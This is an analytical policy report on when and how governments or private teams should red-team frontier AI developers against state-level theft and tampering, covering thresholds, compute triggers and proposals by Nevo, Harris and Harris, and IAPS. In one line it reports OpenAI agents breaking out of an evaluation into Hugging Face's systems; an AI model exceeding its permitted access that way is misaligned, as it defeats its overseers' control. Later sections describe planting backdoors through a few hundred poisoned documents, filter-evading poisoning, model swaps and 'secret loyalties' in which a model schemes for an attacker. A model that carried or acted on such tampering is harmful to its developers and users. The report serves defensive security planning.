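The frameworks disagree most about hacking, which may be the ability an intelligence service wants most. OpenAI would stop development if a model could break into hardened systems unaided. DeepMind would aim for security of about SL2, the level RAND designed against opportunistic professionals. None of Anthropic's four thresholds is about hacking. Because the companies' thresholds differ, a government would have to write its own to decide when to test.

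### How OpenAI handled its first Critical model

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in one of its models for the first time. Its staff reached that conclusion about Astra, which was still in development, on the night of 6 August after a few days of evaluations. The company announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI tightened isolation and encryption and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, but allowed other work on the model to continue. It also planned for government agencies and AI safety organisations to test what the model could do. The announcement included no plan for an outside team to attack OpenAI.

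OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 more recently published flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. While working on them, Astra found and used two zero-days. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. These results are strong evidence that Astra had crossed the threshold, but they don't show how difficult the model would be to steal.

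OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. By then, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it had encrypted Astra's checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that a developer saves during training. If a three-month test like the one designed for Alder had begun on the day of the announcement, 7 August, it would have ended two months after the release. In November OpenAI announced that researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would use its models to challenge its defences. OpenAI described this as its next "security sprint", an exercise whose timing it decides itself.

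Astra was a clear case, but many others will be harder to judge. OpenAI treats any single evaluation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it wanted. At both companies, the people who make the final decision also run the business. If crossing a threshold meant months of test attacks by an intelligence agency, they would have another reason to decide a borderline model had not crossed it.

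The thresholds also change. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic revised its research threshold twice and its threshold for new weapons once. Under the July revision, Anthropic does not count the research threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress slow down, so that the overall pace stays the same. This rule suits a threshold meant to catch runaway progress, but it suits a security test less well, because someone who stole the model would get its full help with research regardless of the pace at Anthropic. A government could set a fixed measure of its own and keep it secret, as with the classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409, so that nobody trains a model to stay just under it. Developers then couldn't predict when a test would be required.

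### The definition in Senate bill S. 3202

The U.S. Senate's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (S. 3202), which Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced in November 2025, has a definition of "covered artificial intelligence technologies" that is better suited to theft. The bill does not provide for a test, and the definition only sets the scope of security guidance that the NSA would write.

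The definition covers advanced AI with critical capabilities that the NSA's director judges "would pose a grave national security threat if acquired or stolen by threat actors". The senators' examples are systems that match or exceed human experts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters, cyber offence, autonomy, persuasion, research and development, and self-improvement. By "threat actors" they mean states and other highly resourced attackers.

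This trigger has three advantages over the developers' thresholds. It depends on the harm a theft would cause, which is what a state-grade test is about. It covers a model as soon as the model has the capability, even if no one outside the company can use it. It also leaves the decision to someone who doesn't profit from the model.

But its examples are too broad. By late 2026 several companies have models that match experts in at least some kinds of research or cyber offence, so a director could reasonably cover every leading developer all the time. That may be right for guidance, which is easy to send to one more company. Tests need a narrower rule, because few teams can carry them out and someone has to choose which developer to test first.

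The director would also need to know that a model exists. Under the bill, the NSA would learn about advanced systems by reading the industry's public documents, interviewing experts, holding roundtables and visiting sites. Developers would have no duty to report a new model, and the director would have no deadline for deciding whether the definition covers it. Congress would have to add a reporting duty and a deadline before anyone could use the definition to trigger a test.

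### Training compute

Legislators have mostly chosen a simpler measure, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies above 10^26. Developers above either threshold must assess and report risks, but neither law requires a red-team attack on the developer.

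A major advantage of using compute as a trigger is that it gives earlier warning than a capability threshold. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, months before anyone can evaluate the finished model.

But compute is becoming a poor guide to capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. A test triggered at California's threshold would have missed those frontier models, which were among the most worth stealing. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high. An agency that relied on them would have tested some models below the threshold, and it could learn the true figure only from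 the developer.

Lowering the compute threshold would help for a while. From 2012 to 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. A threshold low enough to catch the best efficient models would by then also catch many mediocre ones. Distillation makes the problem worse, since it can give a small model much of a large one's ability for a fraction of the compute.

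A compute threshold is more useful as an early notice than as the trigger itself. An agency that hears of a large training run in advance can reserve a team and vet its members, then wait for evaluations of the model before deciding how hard to attack. The start of a run could also serve as the notice, without anyone having to count operations. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. That rule would take effect earlier than any capability threshold, but it would require documents rather than a test, and somebody would still have to define "frontier".

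### Contracts, critical infrastructure and the calendar

Other triggers depend on the company rather than the model. Banerjee and Aarne propose a phased pilot of such tests and would attach them to federal contracts. A contract is easy to verify, and the developer consents to the test by signing it. Many developers would have a reason to sign. Nevo cites an increase of almost 1,200 percent in the value of AI-related federal contracts in the year to August 2023, to as much as $4.6 billion.

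A developer can avoid a test required by a federal contract by not selling to the government. Such a contract also usually concerns a finished product, while a spy would prefer the unreleased model that will replace it. If the contract covers only the systems that serve a federal customer, the test would exclude that model and the research network that holds it. To include them, the agency would have to write the contract to cover the whole company.

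A government could instead put the most important developers on a list of critical infrastructure and test all of them. European financial regulators already do something similar under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. They select the banks and other firms whose failure would matter most, and each must undergo a simulated attack based on real intelligence about its enemies at least every three years. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to require frontier developers, and the companies that host and deploy models, to secure the systems they control, a duty that would also depend on a company's role.

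A list is fairer than a contract because a company can't opt out, but somebody has to keep it current. A small firm that trains a dangerous model with an efficient new method would be missing from it, possibly for years, while a large firm that has fallen behind its rivals would stay on it and take up testers' limited time.

With a fixed calendar, such as Nevo's quarterly exercises, nobody has to measure or designate anything. Developers already publish some documents on a schedule. Anthropic, for example, publishes a risk report every three to six months. Regular tests also catch faults that arise between models, such as when engineers add a tool or an administrator forgets to close an account. But staff who know the date can prepare for the test, so the date should vary within each period. Frequent tests also have to be short, which rules out slow methods that a state could use, such as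 getting someone hired and waiting a year for them to be promoted.

### Defences take longer to build than models

The main objection to waiting for a dangerous capability is lead time. A developer can learn within days that a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra, but it needs years to build purpose-made data centres, obtain tamper-resistant chips and vet its staff. The weights are also on its servers from the moment training ends, before anyone has finished evaluating them. If the developer starts building defences only when the capability appears, a thief has years to steal the model before they are ready. A test triggered at that point would find faults that the developer has no time to fix.

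Astra's history supports part of this. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from strengthening its research systems late. It had to hurry because of Astra and an earlier incident in which its agents broke out of an evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and in mid-August a significant number of its training and evaluation jobs had yet to move to more secure systems. The new monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

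OpenAI was ready to release Astra in under four weeks, but that is not proof that a developer can catch up quickly. The measures it took in that time were ones that engineers can apply in software: isolation, encryption, monitoring and better refusals by the model. Most of them address misuse by customers or unauthorised actions by the model. They do little to secure a developer's buildings, chips, suppliers and staff, which an intelligence service would exploit. Anthropic admitted that same month that no frontier developer could stop state attackers who chain new zero-days, which suggests that the slower work of securing these had hardly begun.

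One remedy is to set the trigger early, with a margin. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for evaluations to show whether a model would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in effective training compute. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, after finding that its methods could not support confident predictions of this kind. OpenAI relies on judgement instead, and starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. This approach is sensible, but it gives a few months' notice at best.

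Nevo proposes building the capacity to protect AI systems from hostile states before anyone knows whether it will be necessary. In 2025 he wrote that if national security came to depend on such protection the next day, the US would still be years away from being able to provide it. He proposed a national programme of two to three years to develop the tools for SL5, which companies and agencies could then deploy quickly if a model turned out to need them. He calls this "optionality" and argues that it does not in itself slow AI development, because nobody has to use the tools until a model needs them. The plan includes small prototype data centres that would double as emergency shelters for models that prove critical only after training.

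This reply is convincing for buildings and chips, but Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars. Relying on defences that nobody has used is also risky. A developer that moves its weights into an unfamiliar facility in a hurry will make mistakes, so it would need to rehearse the move, with a red team present, well before the emergency.

The lead-time argument supports testing early, even when no new buildings are needed. A red team mostly attacks the company's login systems, offices, suppliers and staff, which change little from one model to the next. A test done while the models are still fairly harmless therefore finds many of the same faults as a later test, and leaves time to repair them. It also puts less at risk if the testers leak something. Capability is thus a better guide to how strong the attacking team should be than to whether to test at all.

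### One model, every trigger

Suppose a company called Alder finishes training a model called Birch on 1 March, using 6 × 10^25 operations. Its staff use Birch until the end of May, and nobody outside the company knows it exists. Alder releases Birch on 1 June and hopes to sell it to a federal agency in the autumn.

Birch can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in hardened browsers without help. It writes much of Alder's code and has access to the systems that will train its successor, but it can't replace Alder's researchers or a weapons expert. Alder's only regular security test takes place every October. The table applies each trigger as if Alder were subject to it.

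| Trigger | Does it apply between March and May? | What Alder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's thresholds | For sabotage, plausibly. For weapons and automated research, no | Publish an analysis of the risks. No test |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Yes, once Alder evaluates Birch | Halt development until it has a security standard. No outside attack |
| Google DeepMind's cyber threshold | Yes | Aim for about SL2. No test attached |
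| EU threshold of 10^25 operations | Yes, if Alder plans to sell Birch in the EU | Notify the European Commission. Under the code, red-teaming and outside reviews, or equivalents |
| California's threshold of 10^26 operations | No | Nothing |
| Definition in S. 3202 | Only if the NSA's director hears of Birch and decides that the definition covers it | Nothing: the NSA's guidance would cover Birch |
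| Start of a frontier training run | It applied earlier, during training | Safety documents before training continues. No test |
| Federal contract | No | Nothing before the autumn |
| Critical-infrastructure list | Only if Alder is already on it | Whatever the list requires, possibly a test every three years |
| Annual test in October | No | Nothing until four months after release |
| Quarterly test | Yes | Undergo an attack |

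Only the quarterly calendar guarantees an attack on Alder while Birch is still secret. That attack would happen even if Birch were harmless, and the calendar gives the testers no reason to try harder even though Birch is dangerous. The capability thresholds are based on danger, but crossing one leads to reports, better controls or a halt rather than an attack.

Several of the triggers depend partly on release, so an internal model is easy to miss. OpenAI applies its regulatory framework to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases and only for risks from a model that gets around oversight. Its Preparedness Framework goes further and covers internal agents that are substantially more capable than earlier systems. Its later account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, treats research, internal use and release as separate stages. The release date hardly matters for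 theft. A spy who stole Birch in March would find it as useful as in June, and would have it three months before Alder's customers.

A workable rule for Alder would combine several of these triggers. Alder would notify the agency of a planned training run in the year before it began. A team able to imitate an OC3 attacker would test Alder regularly, whatever its models could do. Once Birch proved able to exploit hardened systems unaided, Alder would have to report that result within days, even if it had no plans to release the model, and an OC4-class team would run the next test.

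Even this would come late for Birch. If the stronger team started on 1 March and worked for three months, it would finish the day before the release, and the repairs that followed would mainly protect Birch's successor. An intruder who had been in Alder's network since the previous year could have copied Birch's weights on the first day.

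## Tests run by intelligence and military agencies

Most people who have run OC4-class attacks work for governments, so several authors have proposed that a government use them to test developers such as Alder. Few have worked out the idea in detail. The earliest proposal, from 2024, is one line in a list, and the most ambitious is two sentences long.

### What the agencies would do

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its security chapter, he predicted that AI would become every intelligence agency's top priority, and that China would devote billions of dollars and thousands of people to targeting American developers. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights of a very advanced model even after the companies ran a crash security programme, and that cutting the chance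 of theft below 10 percent would take something close to a government project.

Aschenbrenner then listed what security on that scale might involve. The only item about testing is "Ongoing intense pen-testing by the NSA or similar". The other items include data centres with no outside connections and the physical security of a military base, researchers working in rooms built for classified material, and a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs. He meant the testing to maintain security at a project the government had already helped to protect, and did not ask the NSA to attack OpenAI as it was in 2024. He did not specify whether the testers should target buildings and staff as well as software. He admitted that he could not properly describe the security needed, and referred readers to RAND.

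In April 2025, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI and national security, proposed in *America's Superintelligence Project* that the NSA work directly with every frontier developer on software and network security (Harris and Harris, 2025). This work would include "very robust" penetration testing, alongside private red teams. For data centres, they wanted current and former special-operations soldiers with experience of disabling enemy facilities to run red-team attacks, penetration tests and tabletop exercises. The soldiers would do this while a site was still being designed and built, because many faults in a building are impractical to fix afterwards. Builders could start with a single AI chip, or a group of eight on a simulated network, let the testers attack it, and correct the faults before building anything larger.

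Harris and Harris worried about destruction, which RAND's 2024 requirements leave out, as well as theft. They pointed out that an attacker who can't get into a well-guarded data centre could disable it, wait for the developer to move its work somewhere less secure, and steal the model there.

In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured a working data centre with former special-operations soldiers and intelligence professionals. One of the former soldiers judged that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The head of security at the site, which was worth about $2 billion, estimated that repairs would take six months to a year. Simple additions to the building could have blocked the cheapest versions of the attack, but Harris and Harris knew of no widely used security assessment that covered it. Nobody tested the attack, so the $20,000 figure is an expert's estimate.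 The visit still suggests that people who have planned such operations notice things that auditors miss.

Nevo is the most specific about who should carry out the attacks. Under his 2025 plan, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would lead quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. They would use zero-days, physical intrusion and social engineering (deceiving staff into helping them), and would receive insider credentials to test defences against a rogue employee. Developers would have to repair critical faults quickly. Nevo does not mention bribery or planted job applicants, which RAND's tests leave out, but the CIA's skill at recruiting people could allow the exercises to include both.

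He pairs the exercises with a counterintelligence programme, in which agencies would collect information on foreign plans to steal, alter or sabotage AI systems and share it with cleared company staff. The red teams could then copy the methods foreign services were using that year.

The agencies probably have enough people to run these exercises. If five developers each faced four exercises a year, and each exercise occupied 100 people for three months, the total would be 500 person-years of work, equal to five full OC4 operations. Based on RAND's figure of more than 100 such operations a year, the exercises would divert up to 5 percent of the agencies' capacity from foreign targets. However, each exercise would be only a quarter the size of a full OC4 operation and far smaller than an OC5 operation.

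### Related proposals from 2025 and 2026

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, published in the magazine War on the Rocks, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) makes a proposal that sounds similar but does not include an attack. He would sort models into three tiers of risk. For the highest tier he wants government-audited data centres, federal vetting and clearance of staff, and a classification system that treats models and the methods for building them as state secrets. A task force of company executives, independent computer scientists and security officials would decide where the tiers begin. An audit alone would have the weaknesses of any checklist. But unlike Nevo's scheme, Arnold's includes a way to decide which systems count as strategically important, and a cleared workforce to whom testers could explain what they had done.

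In July 2026 a group from RAND, the security company Irregular and several other organisations drew up a list of priorities after interviewing more than 20 leaders and experts. Their report, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes government-led red-teaming of frontier developers among its suggested projects but does not choose an agency to lead it. The group thinks continuous or nearly continuous testing may be worth more than occasional exercises, and mentions the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two inspectors full-time at every operating reactor. Testers based at a developer would come to know its systems very well, but its guards would also come to recognise them, so the developer would need other people to test whether the guards notice a stranger.

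Two other lines of work involve the NSA but would not test a developer's defences. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends that the NSA and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lead a pilot that uses AI to expand penetration testing and red-teaming of federal networks. Defense One (2026) reported in August on the NSA's interest in access to frontier models. Such access could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government machines or using one to test classified networks. In each case the NSA would be a user of the model and would learn little about how easily someone could steal it.

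| Proposal | Who leads | Target | How often | Who must act on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | The NSA "or similar" | Not specified | Continuously | Not specified |
| Harris and Harris | The NSA with private red teams; special-operations soldiers for data centres | Every frontier developer's software and networks; new data centres | No interval for networks; during design and construction for data centres | Not specified |
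| Nevo | The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA | Strategically important AI systems | Every quarter | Repair of critical faults is mandatory, but no one is named to enforce it |
| Arnold | Government auditors | Data centres for high-risk models, by audit only | Not specified | Not specified |
| Gekker and colleagues | The government, with no agency named | Frontier developers | Possibly continuously | The developer, to deadlines that a company policy or regulation would have to enforce |

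### Who repairs what the testers find

A former OpenAI researcher gave Harris and Harris an example of why the last column matters. He said one flaw at the company could give a person access to the weights of its most valuable model. Another, which a red team had found, would have let any employee copy weights off the servers undetected. Staff had recorded the red team's finding in internal documents and on Slack, but according to the researcher, managers and security teams left both flaws open for months. If this account from one unnamed person is accurate, the red team had done its job, and a more skilful team from the NSA would have found another flaw that the company left unfixed.

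So Nevo's requirement for rapid repair may matter more than his choice of attackers. Someone would have to enforce it, though, and none of his three agencies regulates AI companies. Gekker and colleagues suggest a possible rule, with two weeks to fix urgent faults, four weeks for high-priority ones, and then a second test to confirm that the repairs work. Two weeks is reasonable for fixing a software error or a badly configured account, but not for altering a building. One defence that Harris and Harris describe against eavesdropping on computers' electromagnetic signals involves moving the servers away from the walls, which would mean redesigning the site. For faults like that, a rule would have to require temporary protection, such as moving the weights elsewhere, until the permanent repair is finished.

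Nevo's plan also gives the NSA a reason to leave its best zero-days out of the exercise or the report. If the NSA entered Alder's network through a zero-day in a widely used program, Alder couldn't repair the program itself. The NSA would have to tell the program's maker, and would then lose a tool that it may be using against foreign targets. It could instead report only what the flaw allowed it to do next, which would help Alder strengthen the defences behind the program but leave the flaw open to any other state that had found it.

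### The evidence that developers are already compromised

Much of the urgency in these proposals comes from the belief that China has already infiltrated American developers. Harris and Harris say it has almost certainly infiltrated every frontier developer in the US, and advise assuming that the Chinese government knows all the developers' algorithmic secrets. They interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, nearly all unnamed, and blacked out many passages of their report, including some of the most important technical ones. They cite the judgement of a former defence official, the opinions of insiders and public cases such as the theft of AI code from Google. They present no forensic evidence of an intruder at any particular developer.

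Other parts of their account are better supported. They visited the data centre and questioned its head of security. They also watched a live demonstration in which an attacker worked out the architecture of a small AI model from the power its hardware used.

The proposals are also less independent of one another than they appear. Arnold takes much of his evidence of weak security, including the $20,000 attack, from Harris and Harris. He also quotes a comparison of AI companies' security to Swiss cheese. The same words appear in a passage by the investor Marc Andreessen that Aschenbrenner reprinted in Situational Awareness. In that passage, Andreessen calls the idea that China has fully penetrated the companies his "own assumption".

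Some later evidence points the other way. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the six Chinese companies' development strategy and describe how the companies used proxies and shared subscriptions to carry it out. The companies would have had less need to do this if Chinese intelligence had been passing them every American secret. But this is weak evidence, because distillation is cheap and low-risk, and an intelligence service might keep what it steals to itself.

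Even if Harris and Harris are right, a red team is a poor way to deal with intruders who are already inside, because an exercise tests whether somebody could get in. To find existing intruders, investigators have to search logs and machines for traces of them. A programme justified by existing penetration should fund that search as well, and should probably start with it, because an intruder in Alder's network could watch the red team work and learn its methods.

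### Can only an agency imitate a state?

The case for putting agencies in charge depends on the claim that commercial testers cannot reproduce what a state does. Nevo gives it half a sentence, and Aschenbrenner puts his version in brackets, noting that private companies lack expertise on state attacks. There are good reasons to believe it:

- **Tools.** A large service keeps a stock of zero-days. By Aschenbrenner's account, some attackers find dozens a year, and these take an average of seven years to detect.
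- **Secret knowledge.** The US keeps its standards for blocking electromagnetic eavesdropping classified. Most experts believe such signals carry too little data to reveal a model's weights, but Harris and Harris think it plausible that some states can extract them this way. A private team can't test for a method it has never heard of.
- **Intelligence.** An agency that spies on foreign services may know which methods they use and which companies they are after.
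- **Practice.** Former operators told Harris and Harris that nobody knows whether a technique works until they have used it on a real adversary. A private firm can't legally get that experience.

The part of the claim about tools is weaker than it was in 2025, because a private team with a model like OpenAI's Astra can now look for its own zero-days. The team would not match a stockpile built up over decades, but it might need only one or two zero-days for a given test.

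Experienced operators are also easier to hire than the claim implies, because operators leave government. Former soldiers spotted the $20,000 attack while on a tour, with no agency in charge. They may know less about the newest methods than current operators, and secrecy rules limit what they can use or explain, but they still found a serious fault.

American agencies also cannot use some of the methods that most distinguish a state from a criminal gang. Harris and Harris describe how Chinese security services pressure researchers through relatives in China, starting with the relatives' health care or careers and going as far as imprisonment. No US agency could do that to an Alder engineer for an exercise. Like a private firm, it would have to assume that the pressure had worked and start the exercise with access to the engineer's account.

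Many thefts also need no special skill. According to Aschenbrenner, a Google engineer accused of taking AI code had pasted it into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. Any competent commercial red team with an employee's login could have tried the same method.

The best reply from people who run private tests is that a team doesn't need a state's tools if the developer gives it the access and information it would have used those tools to get. Gekker and colleagues, several of whom work for Irregular, propose giving testers insider credentials, the system's design, physical access to the site and the kind of network access a zero-day would provide. RAND's SL3 tests already include the credentials and the design.

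Suppose a foreign service has a zero-day in the software that Alder's staff use to log in. To simulate an attack using that flaw, Alder gives a private team control of the login server. The team then tries to reach the weights, and Alder learns whether its other defences hold and whether anyone notices. An agency using the real flaw would learn much the same once it controlled the server. The private test also doesn't use up a zero-day, so it avoids the conflict in Nevo's plan.

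Alder doesn't learn from this test whether its alarms would have caught the original break-in, and it has to guess which systems a state could take over. If the flaw the foreign service can actually exploit is in the software that watches for intruders, a test that starts at the login server may miss the most dangerous route. Gekker and colleagues want realistic intelligence to guide these assumptions, and an agency is the best source of it.

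Irregular sells red-teaming, as the paper discloses, so its staff would profit if developers accepted this reply. That is a reason for some caution about the paper's view that commercial red-teaming is generally available against OC3 attackers and some OC4 ones. The paper's authors also concede that no commercial service can fully simulate OC5, the top class of attacker. This concession is more credible because it limits what Irregular can promise its customers. Sella Nevo is also a senior author of the paper, so his objection to commercial testers now applies mainly to OC5 attackers and some OC4 ones.

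An experiment could test this by having a private team with simulated access and an agency team with its own tools attack identical mock sites, with a referee comparing the faults they found. Gekker and colleagues call for research into whether different assessors reach consistent results, and this experiment would be a useful start. Until someone runs it, it is reasonable to think that developers need agencies to choose the assumptions and test against secret methods, while private teams can do much of the attacking.

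### Consent, secrecy and money

None of these authors explains how a developer would agree to an attack by its own government. Harris and Harris note that US agencies are not free to spy on American companies, which makes permission essential, and they report that some developers discourage staff from speaking to the government at all. Nevo chooses the CIA, but the National Security Act of 1947 denies it police powers and any role in internal security. He does not discuss whether the Act would allow the CIA to lead a break-in at an American company, even with the company's permission.

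Developers may also hesitate because the NSA has other dealings with them, which *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, December 2026) likened to a secret regulatory regime. A team that searched for Alder's most valuable research would see the work that such a regulator might want to slow down. Alder would want a promise that the testers would not share their notes with anyone else, but none of the proposals provides one.

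The proposals cover protecting secrets in general more than who may read the test results. Aschenbrenner and Arnold want much stricter secrecy around AI research but do not mention test reports. Nevo would speed up security clearances so that agencies can share intelligence with company staff. The same clearances might let those staff read the findings, though he doesn't mention this use. Gekker and colleagues suggest cleared assessors and several levels of disclosure to protect a company's proprietary information, but leave the rules for sensitive findings to a future project.

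No proposal puts a price on the tests. The tens of billions of dollars in Nevo's plan are for building secure data centres. Harris and Harris want the government to pay directly for the security of a national AI project, because investors have little reason to. Arnold describes security spending as a joint investment by the government and the companies. Gekker and colleagues want every test specification to state the budget and years of expert work the test requires, but they give no figures.

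## A phased pilot shared between agencies and private firms

Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne's programme for IAPS, set out in *AI Integrity* (2026), is the most detailed so far. It divides the attack between government and private teams. Teams from the intelligence agencies try to break into a developer's systems, while private specialists in machine learning start as if they had already broken in and try to corrupt a model.

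### What the attackers would try to change

The programme is mainly about tampering, but its break-in tests would also expose some routes to theft, because a spy who can reach the machines that train a model may be able to copy the model too.

IAPS distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in ordinary benchmarks. Subversion can range from a crude political slant to a narrow backdoor triggered by a single phrase. IAPS worries most about a "secret loyalty", in which the model schemes for the attacker in every situation, without a trigger. It judged that the models of the time could not yet do this.

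An attacker can tamper with a model at several points. Pre-training, the longest stage, draws on public text, so anyone can publish poisoned text and hope that the developer collects it. Later stages use mostly private datasets. An attacker usually needs inside access to poison those, but can then study the developer's filters and write data that gets past them. An attacker could also train a corrupted model elsewhere and swap it for the real one.

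An attacker may need very little poisoned data to plant a backdoor in a model. IAPS cites research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents, about 287,000 tokens in all, were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. IAPS then considers a far larger model, trained on 100 trillion tokens. If a filter caught 99.9 percent of the poisoned data, the attacker would have to plant 1,000 times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only about three millionths of the training data. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a model almost 400 times the size of the largest one in the experiment.

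### Why IAPS separates the two attacks

To subvert a model from inside, an attacker must break into the developer's systems and know how to tamper with the training process. According to IAPS, ordinary red teams are good at breaking in but know little about machine learning, while specialists in attacking models may lack the skills of a state's operators. Few teams have both sets of skills, so IAPS proposes two exercises.

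In the infrastructure exercise, intelligence teams would try to gain unauthorised access to the stores of training data, the computing clusters and the systems that engineers use to build models. The Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon or the intelligence community would set up the programme, though IAPS does not pick one. IAPS lists network intrusion, stolen credentials and insider access as ways in, but does not specify which the teams may use.

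In the machine-learning exercise, a private firm starts with some level of access and tries to sabotage or subvert a model. IAPS suggests Gray Swan AI, Palisade Research or Trail of Bits.

The shortage of experts with both skills is a real problem, but instead of splitting the test, an agency could add a few machine-learning specialists to its own team. They would need security clearances, and the agency would have to let them see how it works, which may be why a split is easier to arrange. IAPS does not discuss a mixed team.

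### Test equipment in place of a live training run

The private firm would attack an isolated cluster with a replica of the training process and representative checkpoints, rather than the model the developer is training. A successful attack on a live run could permanently ruin the model and waste millions of dollars in computing. IAPS accepts that using a replica makes the test less realistic, and is not confident that it would still be realistic enough.

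How useful a small replica is depends on the attack. For a simple backdoor, it may be a fair test, because the same 250 documents worked on models that differed about twentyfold in size. However, another study that IAPS cites, of 24 frontier models, found that larger models learn malicious behaviour from a little poisoned data more quickly, so a small replica might understate the danger. It would be a poor test for secret loyalties, because it may be too weak to scheme on anyone's behalf.

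A replica also lacks the people who watch a real run. IAPS expects developers to notice crude damage to the weights because they save checkpoints and record how well each one performs. Engineers who know a cluster is there for an exercise will look at those records differently from engineers facing a release date. The test can therefore show whether tampering left evidence in the records, but not whether engineers on a real run would have checked them.

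Pre-training is the hardest stage to test. Later training may remove the effects of the poisoning, so testers have to follow the model through every stage to find out whether the attack worked. If they poisoned a real run and could not undo the damage, the developer might have to start again. IAPS says it is uncertain how to red-team these attacks at all.

### From generous access to restricted access

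In the opening rounds of the machine-learning exercise, the attackers have full access to the system, knowledge of its defences and plenty of time. Later rounds remove these advantages step by step. The purpose is to find the minimum defences the developer's own team needs to detect and block an attack.

Suppose Alder hires a firm to attack a replica of the training process for its model Birch. In the first round, the firm can read Alder's filters and write to the post-training data. It plants a backdoor, and Alder's reviewers miss it. In the second round, the firm can still write to the data but can't see the filters, and the reviewers miss the backdoor again. In the third round, the firm can only submit data as an outside supplier would, and the reviewers catch the backdoor. Alder now knows that hiding its filters is not enough and that it has to control who can write to the dataset. It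 could require two people to approve every change, as IAPS recommends.

Starting with generous access saves effort when the defence is strong, because if the attackers fail with every advantage, Alder has less reason to pay for the harder rounds. At present the attackers will probably succeed. IAPS describes a poisoning method, Phantom Transfer, that defeated a filter even when the AI model doing the filtering was given an exact description of how the attack worked and what behaviour it would produce. Alder will therefore learn most from the later rounds.

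Attackers who read the filters in one of those rounds will remember them in the next, even if their access is then restricted. IAPS does not address this flaw. Alder would need a new team for each round or would have to change its filters between rounds.

### Volunteers first, then possible compulsion

The programme begins with one or two major volunteer companies, so that the organisers can refine their methods and build trust. Two or three more volunteers could join in the second year. By the third year, participation could become mandatory for every frontier developer that has federal contracts above some value or that the government has designated as critical infrastructure.

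Three to five companies would have taken part by the end of the second year. Elsewhere in *AI Integrity*, IAPS names five frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If the voluntary years went well, a requirement to take part would mainly affect a company that had refused to join, which might be the one that most needs testing. Companies that volunteer early are probably the most confident in their security, so good pilot results would not be reassuring about the others.

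IAPS leaves the contract value blank and does not name a law that would make participation mandatory. It calls the exercises "periodic" without setting an interval. In its conclusion, it describes the recommendations as free of regulatory burdens on industry, which is hard to reconcile with a compulsory third year. It sets no deadline for fixing faults and requires no retest, so a company could complete all three years without fixing them.

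### Classified findings and anonymised lessons

IAPS wants the government to classify the results so that adversaries cannot use them as a guide, and to share anonymised lessons with the participating companies.

Anonymity would not work in the pilot. A single participant would have no one to share with, and two would each know whose faults they were reading about. Even with five, a lesson about an unusual chip or storage system could identify the company it came from. The rule also withholds lessons from companies outside the programme, which gives them a reason to join but does not improve their defences in the meantime.

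Antitrust law may also be an obstacle. IAPS warns that existing exemptions may not protect companies that exchange information about attacks such as data poisoning. It asks the Department of Homeland Security to create an exemption for a proposed centre where developers and agencies would share warnings. Lessons from the red-team exercises might need the same protection.

### Failures that fall between the two tests

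According to IAPS, the split still allows the programme to test "the complete attack surface". Together, the two exercises may cover every part of a developer's systems, but an attacker also has to get from one part to the next, and neither exercise tests that.

In a model swap, for example, the intelligence team might reach the server that holds Birch's weights and stop there, because its job was to gain access. The private firm might produce a corrupted version of Birch on the replica, where nothing prevents it from loading the result. Neither would find out whether Alder's real server accepts a model without a valid signature. IAPS recommends signature checks to guard against swaps.

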